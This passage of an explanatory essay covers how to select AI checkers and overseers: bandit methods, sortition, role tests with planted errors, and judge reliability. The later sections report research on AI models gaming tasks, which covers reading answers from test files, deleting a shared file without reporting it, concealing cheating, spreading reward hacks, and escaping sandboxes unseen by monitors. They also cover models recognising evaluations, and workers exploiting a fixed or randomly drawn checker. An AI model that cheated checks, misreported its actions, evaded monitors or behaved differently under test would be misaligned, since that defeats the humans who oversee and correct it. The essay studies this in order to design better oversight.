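EXP3 draws judges at random, giving those with higher weights a better chance. If one of five judges has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, the first has a 31% chance of selection and each of the others about 17%. A good result raises a judge's weight, so EXP3 gradually favours judges that have worked well. The increase is larger for a judge that was unlikely to be drawn, to compensate for its having fewer chances to score.

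*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared EXP3 with a language model in a related job. Nine models trained by competing on questions that a "leader" chose. In one version the leader was EXP3, which learned from how informative each contest had been. In a pilot version it was Gemini, which received the models' reputation scores and a numerical description of each model. The table also includes an earlier method that drew the questions at random.

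| Who chose the questions | AlpacaEval (instructions) | GPQA (science) | MBPP (programming) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.65 | 26.3% | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| Random draw | 7.53 | 31.3% | 63.4% | 68.6% |
| EXP3 | 8.08 | 36.4% | 64.3% | 68.2% |

The random draw did better than Gemini on all four tests, though only barely on TruthfulQA. EXP3 did better than the random draw on three. GPQA has only 99 questions, so each gap in that column is five answers and could be chance. The experiment suggests that a capable model can choose worse than a random draw when it doesn't learn from the results of its choices. But the leader chose training questions, not overseers, so this is only an analogy for promotion.

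Research on bandits and judges has mostly asked a different question too. Zhu and colleagues credit Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, with treating the choice of judge as a bandit problem. In fact the options in that algorithm are the answers waiting for a mark, and the judge stays the same. After marking every answer a few times, the algorithm repeatedly chooses the answer with the highest

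estimated variance of its marks / number of marks so far

An answer with 20 marks and a variance of 4 scores 0.2, and one with five marks and a variance of 0.5 scores 0.1, so the first gets the next mark. In a test on 1,000 answers, with GPT-4.1 nano judging helpfulness, the largest error in any answer's average was 0.265 after 50,000 marks. Dividing the marks equally gave a largest error of 0.291, even after 100,000 marks. The method needs far fewer marks, but it assumes that the judge is right on average, so it can't find or replace a biased one.

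*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) comes closer to choosing overseers by their record. It trains predictors of how reliable each judge will be on a given case, and uses them to pick a small jury. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged short answers about as well as the other models but did much worse on long ones, and the system selected it least often for those. A single score for each model, whether as a worker or as a judge, would have hidden this difference. Rotation would have given Gemini 2.0 Flash the same share of long answers as the other models.

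### Drawing decision-makers by lot

Choosing decision-makers by lottery has a much longer history in politics, where it is called *sortition*. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) considers how well sortition serves groups that have to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The paper is about online organisations whose members vote, but its arguments also apply to a pool of checkers.

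The main argument against sortition is that it discards the knowledge of everyone who isn't chosen. The Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Nine voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 73% of the time, and drawing one of them to decide alone lowers that to 60%. The loss would be smaller for language models, because their errors overlap and the other eight would add less.

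The loss is greater when one member of the pool is much better than the rest. Suppose one checker is right 90% of the time and four are right 60% of the time, again with independent errors. A checker drawn by lot is right 66% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all five is right 79% of the time. The best possible rule gives each vote a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the voter's chance of being right. The best checker's weight is 2.20 and each of the others has 0.41. Together the four have 1.62, so they can never outvote the best one, and the rule is right 90% of the time. A lottery excludes that checker in four draws out of five.

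Strnad also objects that a small random draw can produce a poor group by chance, and that the most expert people may decline to serve because their time is valuable. The strongest model may also be missing from a pool, because a designer left it out as too expensive to run.

A lottery gives everyone in the pool an equal chance, which for people is partly a matter of fairness. For models, it is useful because a poor early record does not prevent a candidate from being tested again, provided that somebody tracks the results. Strnad also notes that a small group can discuss a question more easily than a large one, and that its members have more reason to inform themselves because each vote is more likely to matter.

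Sortition's other advantage is unpredictability. Algorand, a blockchain network, draws a new group of members for each decision, so nobody can know in advance whom to bribe or pressure. Strnad warns that Algorand's success may not carry over to other settings, because its members repeat the same task and have strong financial reasons to do it honestly.

Something similar could happen with AI agents even without bribery. A worker that learns by trial and error against one permanent checker may learn to produce whatever that checker accepts, including work with faults the checker can't detect. If the checker changes unpredictably, the worker has to satisfy the whole pool, and the faults most likely to remain are those that every checker misses. Zhu and colleagues' experiment could not measure this benefit because the models they tested did not adapt to their judges.

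Repeated attempts can cancel the benefit. Suppose one of five checkers would accept a certain faulty piece of work. A single submission then has a 20% chance of getting through. If the worker may submit it ten times and each attempt goes to a newly drawn checker, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 89%. A designer can prevent this by returning resubmitted work to the checker that rejected it.

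When judges rotate in a fixed order, anyone who has seen one full cycle can predict who comes next. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the questions before assigning the judges, so that no judge gets all the questions on one subject. If the workers can't see the shuffled order, they also can't predict which judge will mark which answer, and each judge still gets an equal share.

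## Testing a model in the overseer's role, and the limits of the test

Replacing an overseer is easy in software, which is one reason to doubt that the Peter principle applies to AI models at all. A reader raised this objection on an online forum after someone wrote that a variation of the principle guarantees that people will use language models just beyond what the models can do reliably. The reader replied that the principle works because a person can be in only one place at a time, people want promotions, and employers are uncomfortable demoting somebody they think well of. A language model can keep doing its old job whatever else it does, and nobody needs to reward it with a better one. If it fails a trial in a new role, the designer can quietly withdraw it.

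The author agreed that the analogy was loose, and said it was about the spread of agents to harder tasks. Once someone makes money from agents in one field, others try similar agents in fields that are probably somewhat harder. The author also doubted that companies would quickly stop using failing models. A model that does half the work may be worth keeping despite its mistakes, and a company that has just replaced its staff with AI may not want to admit the error and rehire them.

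The reader is right about copying and rewards. But before a model can be withdrawn after a failed trial, someone has to notice the failure, and a bad overseer is harder to notice than a bad worker. When a worker's code fails, a button doesn't work, but code with an error that the checker missed looks the same as good code. A checker that accepts everything causes no complaints until the errors do damage. The author's reply raises a separate problem that a lottery can't solve, because a task too hard for every model in the pool is too hard for whichever one the designer draws.

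### How to run a role test

A role test measures the candidates at the overseer's own job. For the online shop's checker, it could have five steps:

1. The designer collects code from the workers that the checker will oversee and plants known errors in some of it, such as a refund that pays twice. The rest is code that the designer knows to be correct.
2. Every candidate checks the same code, with no hint of where the errors are.
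3. The designer counts each candidate's catches (the share of faulty pieces it rejects) and false alarms (the share of correct pieces it rejects).
4. The candidate whose mistakes would cost least becomes the checker.
5. The designer keeps planting a few errors in the live work. If the checker's catch rate falls below what the runner-up would achieve, the runner-up takes over.

The planted errors should cover everything the checker has to detect. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. A test with only coding mistakes would not show whether the checker notices a worker reading customers' payment records without permission.

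Planted errors can't test how well a manager divides up a project, but the designer can test this by putting each candidate in charge of the same teams on the same projects and comparing the results. The Essex experiment similarly used random assignment to separate managers' contributions from those of their workers. Language models allow a cleaner comparison than people do, because a fresh copy of each team can start every project with no memory of the previous manager.

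In the following invented example, the worker score and the role test pick different models. The workers produce 1,000 pieces of code a week, of which 100 are faulty, and a missed fault costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The weekly cost is therefore

20 × faults missed + false alarms

| Model | Worker score | Faults caught | False alarms | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70% | 12% | 708 |
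| B | 84 | 85% | 10% | 390 |
| C | 78 | 80% | 4% | 436 |

Merit promotion picks model A, the checker with the highest expected loss. A lottery has an expected loss of 511, and the role test picks B, which has an expected loss of 390. The best choice also depends on the job. If a missed fault did less than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm, C would be a better checker than B because it rejects much less correct code.

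Luck also affects the results of a role test. With 200 planted errors, the 15-point gap in catch rate between A and B is very unlikely to be chance, but the 5-point gap between B and C could easily be. The test would need roughly 460 planted errors for that gap to be twice its standard error. The winner's measured catch rate will also tend to be slightly too high, for the same reason as a top score on a leaderboard, so the designer should measure it again on new errors before relying on it.

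Step 5 compares the checker with its possible replacement, whereas the demotion rule in the simulations of human careers compares an employee's performance with their own in an earlier job.

### A judge that looks good on average

Some checkers choose the best of several pieces of work rather than accepting or rejecting a single one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows how the usual way of testing such a judge can mislead. The judge, GPT-5, scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, a level many teams would consider good enough.

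Landesberg then measured what a user would gain by always taking the answer with the highest mark:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Recovery was only 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between GPT-5's marks and the reference scores was 0.27. The overall correlation was higher mainly because some prompts got better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's marks and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. GPT-5 could often tell that all the answers to a prompt were poor, but that doesn't help in choosing between them.

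Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different marks, and it gave both answers the same mark in 67% of the pairs. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same mark has to pick at random, so the expected quality of its pick is about 0.74.

The same model did much better when Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of those pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, so recovery would be lower on harder pairs. Direct comparison helped less consistently when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

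A role test therefore has to give candidates the same kind of decision, in the same format, as the job will. If the shop's checker will choose among three versions of the refund code, high average agreement with experts across the whole project doesn't show that it will choose the right one.

### Benchmarks, real work and unknown answers

Even on ordinary work, models with similar benchmark results can perform very differently. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were nearly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

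An overall index can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the previous version of Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A designer who chose a code checker by the overall index would have picked the model weaker at software engineering.

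The 17-point gap at Epoch calls for some caution. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round, in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65%, so models with close scores on the index don't always differ much at work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the previous round had only 11 tasks. If the later round was of similar size, two or three tasks could account for much of the gap.

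Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark results differ from performance on real work because benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train their models for them. In Epoch's tests, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

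This mistake is worrying because noticing that a result comes from a faulty setup is an important part of an overseer's job. Models made another mistake in the later round, when they preferred their own output to better work by people. But Epoch mostly tested its models as workers, and the results don't show which would be the best overseer.

Epoch's method shows how to test a role when the work has no single right answer. People who know the job list what good work must contain, then grade the candidates against that list. This takes more effort than running a benchmark, and it works only while people can still recognise good work.

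That condition is hardest to meet for work that people can't check themselves, because nobody knows which answers are right, yet this is the work for which a designer most wants an AI overseer. Planted errors don't solve the problem, because they include only errors that somebody thought of. Suppose 70% of the workers' real errors resemble the planted ones, and a checker catches 90% of those but only 30% of the others. The role test would give a catch rate of 90%, but the checker would catch only 72% of the real errors. Testing for contradictions, as Gorbett and colleagues did, doesn't require known answers, but it reveals only some of the errors.

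A role test also goes out of date when stronger workers arrive, whether the overseer is meant to catch honest errors or deliberate misbehaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. But several properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

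In one experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. But a designer who had tested a monitor only on the earlier models would have expected far fewer undetected escapes than Mythos achieved.

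Test results may also be less reliable when workers learn from the checker's verdicts. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training began was a poor predictor of how well it worked once a model was training against it.

### Candidates that notice the test

A model might work more carefully during a role test, as people tend to do during an inspection. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

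Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, recognising a test, from *evaluation invariance*, behaving the same way whether or not one suspects a test. Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined the models' internal states during its own audits. It found signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and that this influenced a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the models behave better or worse.

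For a checker, the size of the problem would depend on two differences:

test result − real catch rate = (s_test − s_live) × (c_suspects − c_otherwise)

Here s is how often the model suspects a test, with one value for the role test and one for live work, and c is its catch rate, with one value for when it suspects a test and one for when it doesn't. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of the test cases and 10% of the live ones, and catches 90% of errors when it suspects a test and 70% when it doesn't. Its catch rate is then 89.2% in the role test but 72% in live work. The live-work and catch-rate numbers are invented, because the published figures are about a model's own conduct, not how well it checks others.

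If either difference is zero, the role test is accurate. A model that suspects a test in 96% of cases, including live ones, would be just as careful at work as under test. Planting errors in live work helps because the model is then less likely to distinguish the test from the job. The choice of overseer is also safe if every candidate improves by the same amount under test, but it goes wrong when one improves much more than the others.

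### When gaming raises the worker score

A model can also get a high worker score by *gaming*, or passing a task's check without properly doing the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. Cheating inflated some models' scores up to fivefold. At that rate, a model that properly solved 10% of the tasks could pass 50% and rank above a model that solved 40% without cheating.

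Strict instructions against cheating, with a warning that it would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions than without them.

Gaming could make the best-scoring worker a worse overseer than a model drawn at random. The following calculation is an illustration of how this could happen, not a finding. Suppose that

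worker score = ability + gaming

overseer skill = ability − c × gaming

where c is the harm that a point of gaming does to oversight. If ability and gaming are unrelated, the covariance between worker score and overseer skill is

variance of ability − c × variance of gaming

So when c times the variance of gaming is larger than the variance of ability, the transfer correlation is negative and a lottery does better than merit promotion. The table shows the effect for ten candidates, with both variances equal to 1.

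| Harm from gaming (c) | Transfer correlation | Best worker's expected overseer skill, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | +1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | +0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.32 | −1.09 |

The designer can do better than a lottery by auditing the candidates' work, as Kouremetis did, and counting only the tasks they solved honestly. The score then measures ability alone. With c at 2, promoting the worker with the best corrected score would do 1.54 points better than a lottery.

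Merit promotion can fail even when gaming does no harm to oversight, if weaker models game more. Without that harm, overseer skill is the same as ability, and its covariance with the worker score is the variance of ability plus the covariance of ability and gaming. This sum is negative if weak models game enough to outscore strong ones. The model that solves 10% of the tasks and passes 50% is an example.

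### How much models differ in gaming

The formula depends on how much gaming varies among the candidates, not on how common it is. If every model gained the same 15 points by cheating, their order would not change. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, suggests that the differences can be very large. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows seven of the 20 models.

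| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

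A designer choosing among all 20 models should take gaming into account. It would matter less in a choice between Astra and Fable, because both rarely cheat. Astra cheated less often than Fable but did worse on Epoch's tasks, so a low cheating rate doesn't guarantee good work. The rates also don't show how many points each model would gain on a particular worker benchmark, which is the quantity the formula uses.

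### Do models that game tasks oversee worse?

The result also depends on c, and the evidence about it is indirect. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake, as is often the case in an overseer's role. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, describes a test in which all five models that AISI gave cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A manager that hid its own shortcuts in this way would be hard to trust to report on its team's work.

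The most relevant experiments are in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which used 20,111 agents running six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When this record showed a cheat that had passed, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen a successful cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record earlier.

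This makes it more plausible that a model that games its work as a worker would also do so as an overseer, for example by approving code without reading it. But all of Vaid's agents were solving tasks, so the experiments don't measure c. For some checkers, c could be negative, since a model that knows how to cheat may be better at recognising cheating by others.

Vaid's results also suggest that a manager's cheating could do more damage than a worker's. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If every worker on a team reads what the manager produces, a cheating manager is a neighbour to all of them. This is an inference, because Vaid did not compare managers with workers.

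Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents still cheated, and most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected". A checker could therefore catch every planted error in a role test and still oversee a team in which cheating spreads. The designer should keep rejected cheats out of the shared record and measure both how often the checker rejects work and what the workers do afterward.
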